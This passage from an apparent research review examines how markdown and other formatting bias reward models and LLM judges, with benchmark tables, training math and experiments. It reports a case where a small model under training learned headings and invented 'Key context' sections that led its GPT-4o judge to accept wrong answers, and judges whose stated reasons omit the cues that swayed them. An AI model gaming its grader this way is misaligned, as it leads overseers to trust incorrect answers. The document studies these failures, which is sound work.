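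Formatting seems to have offset the error. Being correct raised a plain answer's score by about 0.42, and adding markdown raised it by about as much, so a plain correct answer and a formatted wrong one scored about the same.

With 183 questions, however, the test could miss a fairly large effect. If the markdown and plain results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 5 percentage points, though it is probably smaller because both use the same questions. With a standard error of 5 points, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 10. A loss of 9 points would lower accuracy from 66% to 57% and remove more than half of FsfairX's advantage over guessing.

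Some markdown answers also add content, which is another problem because the extra details could dilute an error or help expose it. In the example about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer attributes the paradox to quantum entanglement instead of superposition, and the markdown version puts "quantum entanglement" in bold, which draws attention to the error.

The grid also covers only chat, where most errors are isolated false facts, so it cannot show whether markdown hides faulty reasoning. The Normal scores for mathematics and code cannot show this either, because they average across the three styles.

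People checked the answers in RM-Bench but did not rate them. The reward model FsfairX processes every word of both versions, whereas a person can skim a list and miss the line with the mistake. A reward model could therefore score a correct plain answer above a wrong formatted one even when the formatting misleads human readers.

### Longer answers and missed errors

The largest difference on the diagonal is between short and long answers. FsfairX chose correctly in 83.6% of concise pairs but about 66% of detailed ones, a gap of nearly four standard errors if the results are treated as independent. Wu and Aji's data also contained weak evidence that a small error is easier to overlook in a longer answer, and the same could be true here. An error that affects much of a 40-token summary would be surrounded by many accurate statements in a 400-token answer.

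But FsfairX also gave longer answers higher scores. Concise answers averaged 40 tokens whether correct or wrong, while detailed wrong answers were about 16% longer than detailed correct ones, so length may account for some of the lost accuracy. This gap was about the same in the plain and markdown versions, so it should not have distorted the comparison between them much.

Another reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, barely penalized a factual error. It gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66, a gain of about 0.19 points, compared with the loss of about 0.01 from the error. RM-Bench would still count the first comparison as a success, although under the Bradley–Terry rule a lead of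 0.01 means the model prefers the correct sentence with a probability barely above 50%.

### Errors that reward models missed in every style

Removing the style bonus would not have made the 2024 reward models reliable. Skywork's Normal score in code was 56.9%. If it chose correctly whenever it detected the error and guessed when it didn't, it detected the error in only about 14% of pairs. The same calculation gives about 32% in mathematics. In the remaining pairs, formatting could decide the result without hiding an error or outweighing one the model had detected.

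Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, so a preference for long answers could in principle affect only the verbosity score. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the concise and detailed plain answers. The correctness score clearly separated correct from wrong answers only in safety. In mathematics and code, the two groups overlapped heavily.

Rating accuracy separately helped GPT-4 in Wu and Aji's experiment, but Nemotron's separate correctness score did not help in the same way in mathematics and code, so it probably missed most of the errors there. This comparison left out the markdown versions, so it cannot show whether formatting made the problem worse.

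### Scores in 2026

The best reward model now gets nearly all of RM-Bench right. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M at 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. The model has about as many parameters as its 2024 predecessor, but its developers trained it on far more preference pairs, about 40 million.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
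|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 40M version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

Most of the improvement on Hard seems to come from better error detection. Fitting the same simple model to the new scores gives an average lead, *m*, of about 1.79 (up from 0.60) and a style bonus, *b*, of about 0.23 (down from 0.66). The new lead with the old bonus would give a Hard score of about 87%, while the old lead with the new bonus would give only about 64%. This split is approximate because *m* and *b* are both measured relative to the spread of the leads, which may also have changed.

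The new scores also limit how many errors markdown could be hiding. Even if every mistake on the Normal pairs occurred where both answers used markdown, accuracy on that subset would still be 100 − 3 × 3.1, or 90.7%. On average across the four domains, markdown therefore hides few errors of this kind from this reward model.

LLM judges can also do well. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% for a judge that uses Qwen3.5-27B and follows a structured evaluation procedure. Other recent judges score much lower. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list the differences between two answers and separate the ones that matter from surface features such as formatting. It averaged 76.1%, against 72.5% for GPT-4o. They call this state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the second-generation Skywork models. A similar judge from Chen,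 Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, averaged 75.7%. Safety scores raise both averages too. Without them, the two judges average about 71% and 70%.

Reward models trained on less data still score much lower when the wrong answer has more formatting. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained several on about 40,500 preference pairs. Their version of Qwen3-8B scored 93.5% on Easy, 76.8% on Normal and 43.0% on Hard, close to the leading reward model of 2024. A reward model trained on a small public dataset today is therefore still likely to have a strong bias toward style, although Wang and colleagues found that retraining on reweighted preferences can raise Hard scores.

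A higher average can come with a stronger style bias. Miao and colleagues also compared a new way of turning a model's internal activity into a score with the standard method, which reads the score from the last token. With the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the new method raised the RM-Bench average from 58.0% to 59.8%. But it raised Easy accuracy from 79.1% to 92.2% and lowered Hard accuracy from 34.7% to 21.1%. By the same calculation as before, the style bonus nearly doubled, from 0.60 to 1.11. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the version more likely to reward a wrong answer for its length and formatting.

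## The same answer in markdown and in prose: what LLM judges prefer

RM-Bench paired answers that differed in correctness as well as style. In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik showed five LLM judges the same answer in markdown and in prose and asked which version was better. Four of the five clearly preferred markdown. The experiment meets only one of the three conditions of the full test, because Soumik varied the formatting but planted no errors in these pairs and did not measure detection. It therefore cannot show whether formatting hides errors. The nearest evidence on errors comes from Soumik's separate tests of step-by-step judging and from other studies of LLM judges.

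### Fifty answers in two formats

Soumik used 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of each answer with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Every judge compared the two versions twice, with the order reversed the second time, and could pick either version or call a tie. A judge that assessed only content would call a tie every time.

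The markdown score is

share of verdicts preferring markdown − share preferring prose

so it runs from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown). A judge that picks markdown 88% of the time and prose 12% of the time scores +0.76. So does a judge that picks markdown 76% of the time and calls the rest ties.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
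|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

Most judges preferred markdown most strongly in mathematics and factual questions, and all five preferred it least in creative writing. GPT-4o's overall score is within one standard error (about 0.14 with 50 questions) of zero, but it averages a mild preference for markdown in factual answers with a preference for prose in creative ones. Each subject has only ten questions, so smaller differences, such as GPT-4o's −0.15 for coding, could easily be chance.

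Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, which would make part of the preference reasonable. But judges prefer markdown most strongly in mathematics and factual questions, where answers are most often simply right or wrong and correctness should matter most.

A preference for longer answers does not explain all of these scores. Soumik also paired short answers with versions padded to about 2.8 times the length. On the same kind of scale, Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12), despite its strong preference for markdown. Llama preferred the longer ones (+0.44), so length could explain some of its markdown score if the markdown versions were longer. The two Gemini judges had the highest markdown scores, but a Gemini model wrote the answers, so these judges may also have favored a familiar style.

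### How much a preference between equal answers matters

A judge can score +1.00 even if it gives markdown only a tiny bonus. When two answers have the same content, that bonus can decide every verdict, provided that the judge is consistent and avoids ties. On 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a public collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, four of the five judges called a tie only 3–4% of the time, while 24% of the human labels were ties. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, also called a tie 24% of the time.

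A judge with a strong format preference could therefore still choose a plain correct answer over a formatted wrong one nearly every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Yin and colleagues' test. Other irrelevant cues also mostly affect close calls. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight judge models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Cues such as a claim that most people preferred one answer reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. Some cues were stronger. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts.

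Format preference does the most harm when a judge misses an error, because the judge then rates the right and wrong answers equally. Suppose a judge detects half of all errors and picks the correct answer whenever it does. When it misses the error, it picks the markdown answer 84% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4 did between equal answers, excluding ties.

| Format of the two answers | Wrong answer chosen |
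|---|---|
| Both in prose | 25% |
| Only the wrong answer in markdown | 42% |
| Only the correct answer in markdown | 8% |

The judge picks the wrong answer much more often when that answer is the one with markdown. Formatting has not hidden any errors, since the judge detects exactly half of them in all three cases, and it has not outweighed any error the judge detected.

### Two human annotators

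To see whether people share the judges' preference, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and picked the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown in 34 of 60 verdicts, or 57%. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose markdown 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% (Llama) and 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Soumik concludes that those four have a bias that human readers do not share.

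Two annotators are too few to establish what readers in general prefer. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. They agreed on 16 of the 30 pairs (53%), when chance agreement at those rates would be half. Soumik gives a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 70%, which treats the 60 verdicts as independent and so reflects little of the variation between readers. An interval that treated the two annotators as a sample of readers would run from 0% to 100%.

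One of the two annotators also designed the study and knew its purpose. A third person picked whichever answer came first in all 30 pairs, so Soumik left those verdicts out. The annotators saw the markdown rendered as headings and bold text, whereas a language model receives the raw number signs and asterisks.

A much larger comparison also found that judges like formatting more than people do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six LLM judges with visitors' votes on 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions. They assumed that

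judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the answers

where the features include length, creativity and bold text. If γ for a feature is positive, judges value that feature more than people do. It was positive for bold text with all six judges, ranging from 0.25 for GPT-4.1 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the human score held fixed, one standard deviation more bold text therefore multiplied the odds of a more favourable verdict by about 1.3 for GPT-4.1 and 2.2 for Llama.

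The answers in that dataset came from different chatbots and differed in much more than bold text, so something that tends to accompany it could be responsible. Maia Polo and colleagues also found no significant gaps between judges and people when they looked only at technical questions, although the smaller sample made gaps harder to detect. In Soumik's data, the judges' preference for markdown was strongest on technical questions. Both results could be right if people also like formatting in technical answers, but two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to test this by subject.

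### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Soumik tested the judges between April and June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Lukassen and colleagues gave the same prompts to two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026, and found that some biases had almost disappeared in the newer ones. Compared with repeating the prompt unchanged, swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 more for GPT-4o, and at most 6 more for each of the 2026 judges.

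Other biases reversed or persisted. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while the 2026 judges penalized them, even when the padded answer was better. Emotional tone and invented citations swayed the new judges at least as much as the old ones. Lukassen and colleagues did not test markdown, and because the other biases changed in different ways, we can't infer from them whether the preference for markdown has faded.

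### Judging step by step

Soumik also tried several ways of making judges more reliable, including requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a collection of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. On the pairs with matched content, the same method lowered Claude's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49.

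The other judges' results do not support the simple explanation that Claude made fewer mistakes because it paid less attention to appearance. Step-by-step judging lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score almost as much as Claude's, from 0.76 to 0.60, but left its accuracy on LLMBar at 83.5%. The remaining three judges gained only 3 or 4 points in accuracy, and none of those gains was significant.

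A judge's accuracy and its preference for formatting can rise together. Soumik tested a method in which the judge analyzes the answers step by step, scores qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, and then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order. The method raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's markdown score also rose slightly, to 0.73.

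LLMBar also does not show what Claude had been getting wrong. The analysis may have helped Claude notice faults it had missed, or give more weight to faults it had already noticed. The attractive features in LLMBar are not specifically markdown, so the 13-point gain does not measure how much the analysis helped Claude catch errors hidden by formatting.

The paper is inconsistent about how many of the improvements on MT-Bench remain significant after correcting for 20 comparisons. It gives three in some places and two in others, probably because Soumik ran two different tests. The disputed improvement is from step-by-step judging with Claude, which raised agreement from 58.0% to 65.2%. The correction requires the third-smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. A regression gave p = 0.0009 for this improvement, but McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the judge changed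 between right and wrong, gave p = 0.004, which is above the threshold. Claude's gain on LLMBar is larger (p < 0.0001) and remains significant after the correction.

### Plausible explanations and a red box

Step-by-step judging does not protect judges against every kind of misleading presentation. Cai and colleagues found that multimodal judges were more likely to accept both right and wrong answers when a plausible explanation came with them. Even when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

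Persuasive explanations made the judges less likely to reject wrong answers, even on questions they could usually answer correctly. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy questions with wrong answers. When asked the questions directly, the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers shown alone but 77% of those shown with a persuasive explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate fell by 6.2 points when the explanations were added.

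Explanations changed confident verdicts too, so they probably don't matter only in close cases. A judge accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they had a plausible explanation, compared with 10% once they had generic text. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers when they came with explanations.

Cai and colleagues also tested something close to a highlight. For questions about objects in photographs, they drew a red box around the object the answer named, whether or not the answer was right.

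| Averages for 12 judges | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| With an explanation | 57.5% | 4.0% |
| With an explanation and a red box | 50.3% | 3.6% |

The box led judges to accept another 7.2% of the wrong answers and hardly changed their verdicts on correct ones. These averages are consistent with masking, in which the box keeps judges from noticing that the object is the wrong one, but they cannot reliably distinguish it from a shift in criterion, in which the box makes judges more willing to accept any answer. Judges were already accepting 96% of the correct answers, so there was little room for change. If only the criterion had shifted, rejections of correct answers would have fallen to about 2.7%, less than one point below the actual figure.

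The box resembles the coloured highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, which led people to accept more wrong answers. Both accurately marked where something was, without showing that the answer had used it correctly.

Cai and colleagues also tested two instructions that might help judges reject wrong answers. Telling judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection rate by 25% compared with explanations alone, and having them answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. The results varied greatly between models. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5 8B's by 1.0 point.

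### Errors and elaborate answers

Some studies have separately measured how judges respond to factual errors and to elaborate answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had judges score single answers from 1 to 10. Planting a factual error cut the average score from 9.20 to 3.38 for GPT-5.1 and from 8.96 to 3.22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding "rich content", meaning extra description and detail, made little difference.

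These judges detected many of the errors. However, Gao and colleagues changed only one thing in each answer, so no answer was both wrong and elaborate. The scores therefore cannot show whether elaboration hides errors.

The researchers kept an altered answer only if a judge based on GPT-4o had given it at least 9 points, yet GPT-4o later gave the answers with errors an average of 4.00. Different instructions may explain the drop, which suggests that instructions can heavily affect how a judge scores the same error.

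Judges can also miss most errors in answers with unchanged formatting. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, planted errors in 54 Korean answers and checked whether the judges' written feedback identified them. When scoring one answer at a time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found 9 of the 54. In 34 of the answers, the error changed only a word or so. GPT-4o found one of these errors and Claude found none.

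When the judges could compare each altered answer with the original, GPT-4o found 26 of the errors and Claude found 32. Paired tests may therefore overestimate how well a judge would detect the same error in a single answer. Both models are old, and the questions drew on Korean culture, which probably made the errors harder to catch.

Of the 2026 experiments covered here, Yin and colleagues' test comes closest to varying markdown and errors independently. One problem asks how many fruits George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The plain solution correctly reaches 490, while the wrong solution has professional formatting. The comparison is incomplete, however, because there are no results for pairs in which both solutions are plain.

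### Reasons that leave out the cue

LLM judges usually explain their verdicts, but experiments with labels suggest that these explanations are a poor guide to whether formatting influenced them. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, they added made-up labels about who or what had written each text, or when.

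On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the label dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% when the dates were reversed. At least 30 of its 100 verdicts must therefore have depended on the labels. Neither judge's stated reasons ever mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found a few exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Swapping the dates still changed how often they chose the first answer, by 37 and 32 percentage points, respectively. On creative writing, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did so only 5% of the time, although the labels still swayed both. All six judges mentioned labels about the writer in no more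 than 2% of their explanations.

Giving weight to a date can be reasonable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be outdated. But if the date was a sensible consideration, the judges that relied on it should have mentioned it more often, even though they had to keep their reasons brief.

Judges can mention formatting indirectly, which they can't do with these labels. A judge that chooses a bulleted answer because it is "clearer and better organised" may be giving an accurate and honest reason, but "more accurate" would be a false reason if the content was the same. Soumik's judges gave reasons for their verdicts on the 50 pairs, so counting how often they mentioned structure and how often they claimed a difference in accuracy would show whether they were open about their preference.

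Explanations are more useful for showing that a judge noticed an error, as GPT-4's did in Wu and Aji's experiment, than for showing that it missed one, because these judges left so much out. A general complaint about accuracy is not enough to show that a judge noticed the error, because judges sometimes invent reasons. When Son and colleagues had judges compare altered answers with the originals, GPT-4o invented reasons for telling them apart in 13 of the 54 pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 16.

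## How preference training amplifies a liking for formatted answers

Most of the LLM judges that Soumik tested preferred markdown even when two answers had the same content. When developers train a model on such judgments, a slight preference among the raters can lead the model to use markdown in nearly every answer. This can happen even if formatting never causes a rater to miss an error.

### From raters' choices to a bonus

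Suppose raters compare formatted and plain versions of the same answers and pick the formatted one 62% of the time. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make these choices as probable as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a choice rate of p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), so the 62% rate gives formatted answers a bonus of about 0.5.

Collecting more votes does not remove the bonus for formatting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces a bias from raters' votes through the reward model to the trained model. Random deviations shrink as developers pool more votes, but a bias that many raters share persists and changes the reward model's scores.

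### From a bonus to a habit

Developers then train the language model to earn high scores while keeping it close to its starting behavior. The usual aim is to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behavior. The ideal solution has a standard form:

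trained probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that question add up to 1.

The exponential is easy to derive when there are only two kinds of answer, plain and formatted, and formatted ones score b points more. Let q be the share of formatted answers before training and p the share afterwards. Developers want the p that maximizes

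p × b − β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the slope to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + b/β

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a formatted answer by exp(b/β). With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. If 20% of answers were formatted at the start, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 37, and the share to about 97%.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of formatted answers, from 20% |
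|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

If a model formats half its answers before training, training with β = 1 raises that share to 62%, which is the rate at which raters choose formatted answers. A smaller β raises it above 62%.

The size of the bonus matters as well as its direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce very different language models.

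*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with users' false beliefs, but its theorem applies to any trait an answer can have. A trait becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among answers with the trait than among those without it. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.) The exponential gives top scores so much weight that a few very high-scoring formatted answers can make formatting more common even if formatted answers score lower on average.

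How much training changes the frequency of a trait also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary. If the model always answers a question with a list, or never does, training has no other kind of answer to select. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training can strengthen a bias in the reward but does not create one.

### What masking would add

A format preference alone is enough to cause this amplification. Masking would do a second kind of harm, because the reward model would penalize errors less in formatted answers. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong, whatever their format, and that the reward model deducts 0.2 points for an error. As before, the bonus is 0.5 and β = 0.1.

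| Invented example | Formatted answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Format preference only | 97.4% | 3.3% |
| Formatting also hides half of the penalty | 97.5% | 8.3% |
| Formatting also hides the whole penalty | 97.8% | 19.6% |

If raters prefer formatted answers but still penalize errors in them fully, the formatting bonus makes right and wrong formatted answers more likely by the same factor, so the error rate falls to 3.3%, just as it would without the bonus. If formatting hides errors completely, training barely reduces the error rate, because almost every answer ends up formatted and the penalty applies only to the few plain ones.

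A preference for formatting can still do harm by outweighing errors when developers keep only the top-scoring answer. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks one. The reward model in this example detects every error, with or without a formatting bonus. With four answers and no bonus, it would pick a wrong answer only if all four were wrong, which happens 0.2% of the time. With the bonus, a formatted wrong answer beats every plain correct one, and the error rate rises to 8.9%.

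### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the whole process in *From Lists to Emojis*. They first counted features in answers that raters had preferred or rejected, using data that included about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. People and GPT-4 both tended to prefer longer answers and answers with bold text or lists, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, but people did not.

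Those answers also differed in content, so the researchers built matched pairs. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, removed only that feature, and recorded how often a rater preferred the original. They counted each tie as half a preference for the original.

| Original preferred | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
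| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

The paper's detailed counts put GPT-4's preference for lists at 71% instead of 75.8%. All four raters strongly preferred bold text but differed on everything else. Like Soumik's scores, these rates don't measure how many points a feature adds, which the exponential formula depends on.

Next, Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create such a preference in a reward model. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every answer with the feature, then added pairs in which the formatted version always won. The percentages on the left are relative to the original data.

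| Pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 500 added pairs were enough partly because they all favored the feature and the reward model had seen no other examples of it. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, unanimous choices keep raising the feature's bonus until training stops. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers sometimes lose, so 500 extra pairs would probably matter less.

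The researchers then used a reward model with both added preferences to select answers or train a model. When it selected the best of n answers from Llama 3 8B, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4% as n increased. These gains are modest given that the reward model chose bold text in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%. Selection cannot change the share with lists much if Llama always uses a list for some questions and never for others.

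Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text and compared three procedures. The first two used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the language model writes five answers per question, the reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the best and worst. The researchers ran DPO once on 60,000 questions and, separately, in three rounds of 20,000 with new answers each time. The third procedure was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which scores the language model's new answers throughout training.

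| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 wins | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The odds of bold text rose about a hundredfold over the three DPO rounds, but that figure is rough because the starting share probably represents 3 answers out of 805. Each round measured distance from the previous round's model, so the shifts could accumulate. In the exponential formula, three such rounds cube the odds multiplier. A multiplier of 2.7 per round would raise the share of formatted answers from 20% to 40%, then 65%, then 83%.

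AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, adjusting for length but not for markdown. This win rate roughly tripled over the three rounds, while accuracy on GSM8K math problems rose by less than four points. Some of the extra wins probably came from more helpful answers, but the judge's preference for bold text and lists may explain others.

The added pairs were not necessary for this effect. The researchers list another model with the same starting point that used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. It came from an earlier project that used a reward model fitted to a larger collection of ordinary preferences.

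These experiments varied formatting but, unlike the full test, did not plant errors or measure whether raters caught them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred one of two solutions until the researchers added bold text to the other, but both solutions reach the correct answer.

### A small model that learned to please its judge

A case from April 2026 also involves false acceptances. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four small models with four kinds of reward. One run trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, and the model earned 1 point if GPT-4o judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise.

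Little changed for about 400 training steps, but then the share of answers judged correct rose to about 95% on both HotpotQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the model had not trained on. At the end of training, Su checked 150 questions from each set by looking for the reference answer, or its main words, in the model's response.

| | Judged correct | Contained the reference answer |
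|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| SimpleQA, after training | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| HotpotQA, after training | 50.7% | 16.0% |

The model had become no more accurate on SimpleQA, yet GPT-4o accepted about six times as many of its answers. The final figures are far below the 95% on the training curves, and Su does not explain the difference. Five repeated gradings of the SimpleQA answers gave between 32% and 34%, so chance variation in the judge is not the reason.

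The model's style had changed a great deal. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in the other runs, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer and used more bullets and bold text.

A sudden rise after a long flat stretch fits the exponential formula. This pattern makes a reward for a rare style hard to notice until the style is already common. For example, a style that starts in 1% of answers appears in only 11% when training has multiplied its odds by 12, but in 60% when the multiplier reaches 148.

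The published percentages also allow a rough check for masking. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 1 of the 138 SimpleQA answers that lacked the reference answer and 7 of the 12 that contained it. After training, it accepted 40 of 140 and 7 of 10. False acceptances rose sharply while verdicts on correct answers hardly changed, as masking would produce. However, there are few correct answers, and a response can mention the reference answer without giving it as the final answer. Training also favored wrong answers that the judge accepted, so the errors themselves were different afterward.

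The "Key context" sections add false content as well as structure, which makes it harder to blame formatting alone. Plausible explanations made judges accept more wrong answers in Cai and colleagues' experiment, and invented context could have had the same effect.

Su tried to isolate formatting by having GPT-4o add headings and bullets to other models' answers without changing the content. The share of answers judged correct rose by 7 to 13 points. For answers from the original Qwen3-4B, it rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. This comes close to testing whether formatting hides errors, since the judge had to decide whether each answer was correct and most of the SimpleQA answers were wrong.

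But GPT-4o can probably answer many factual questions that a model with 4 billion parameters cannot, so it may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. When a newer OpenAI model reformatted the answers, the scores of models other than the HotpotQA-only one rose further, by 12 to 17 points. Su sees this as a clearer sign of formatting bias, but a more accurate model would also correct more answers. Checking how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer would separate the two explanations.

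Reformatting the HotpotQA-only model's own answers lowered the share judged correct on HotpotQA by 4 to 5 points. Su attributes this drop to the model having already found the style the judge liked best. But on SimpleQA, reformatting by GPT-4o raised the share judged correct by 10 points, which does not fit that explanation.

Only 1 of the 16 runs went wrong this way. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asked whether the answer matched the reference, and has not seen the problem again in many more runs. If the problem still occurred in 1 run out of 16, it would take about 46 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but the post does not give the number of later runs.

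### What voters reward

How much human raters reward formatting is harder to establish. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with terms for formatting differences between the two answers, while accounting for which models wrote them.

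An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. The figure was 9% for headings and 7% for lists. Longer answers tend to contain more of all three. After the researchers also adjusted for length and language, bold text raised the odds by 11% and headings by 7%, while the effect of lists was too small to distinguish from zero.

Increasing the odds by 19% turns an even split into 54% to 46%, a difference few voters would notice in their own choices. If bold text caused the whole difference, a reward model fitted to these votes would score the style with more bold about 0.17 higher. Training with β = 0.1 would then multiply that style's odds by about 5.7, enough to raise it from 20% of answers to 59%.

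These votes cannot show whether bold text was the cause, because better models may also format more. Zilinskas and colleagues removed the estimated effect of formatting from the ranking, which should have brought it closer to tests of ability if formatting only distorted the votes. The adjusted ranking matched all seven tests slightly less well than the original, although none of the differences was significant. Some models still moved a long way, and mistral-large-2512 fell from 3rd place to 24th.

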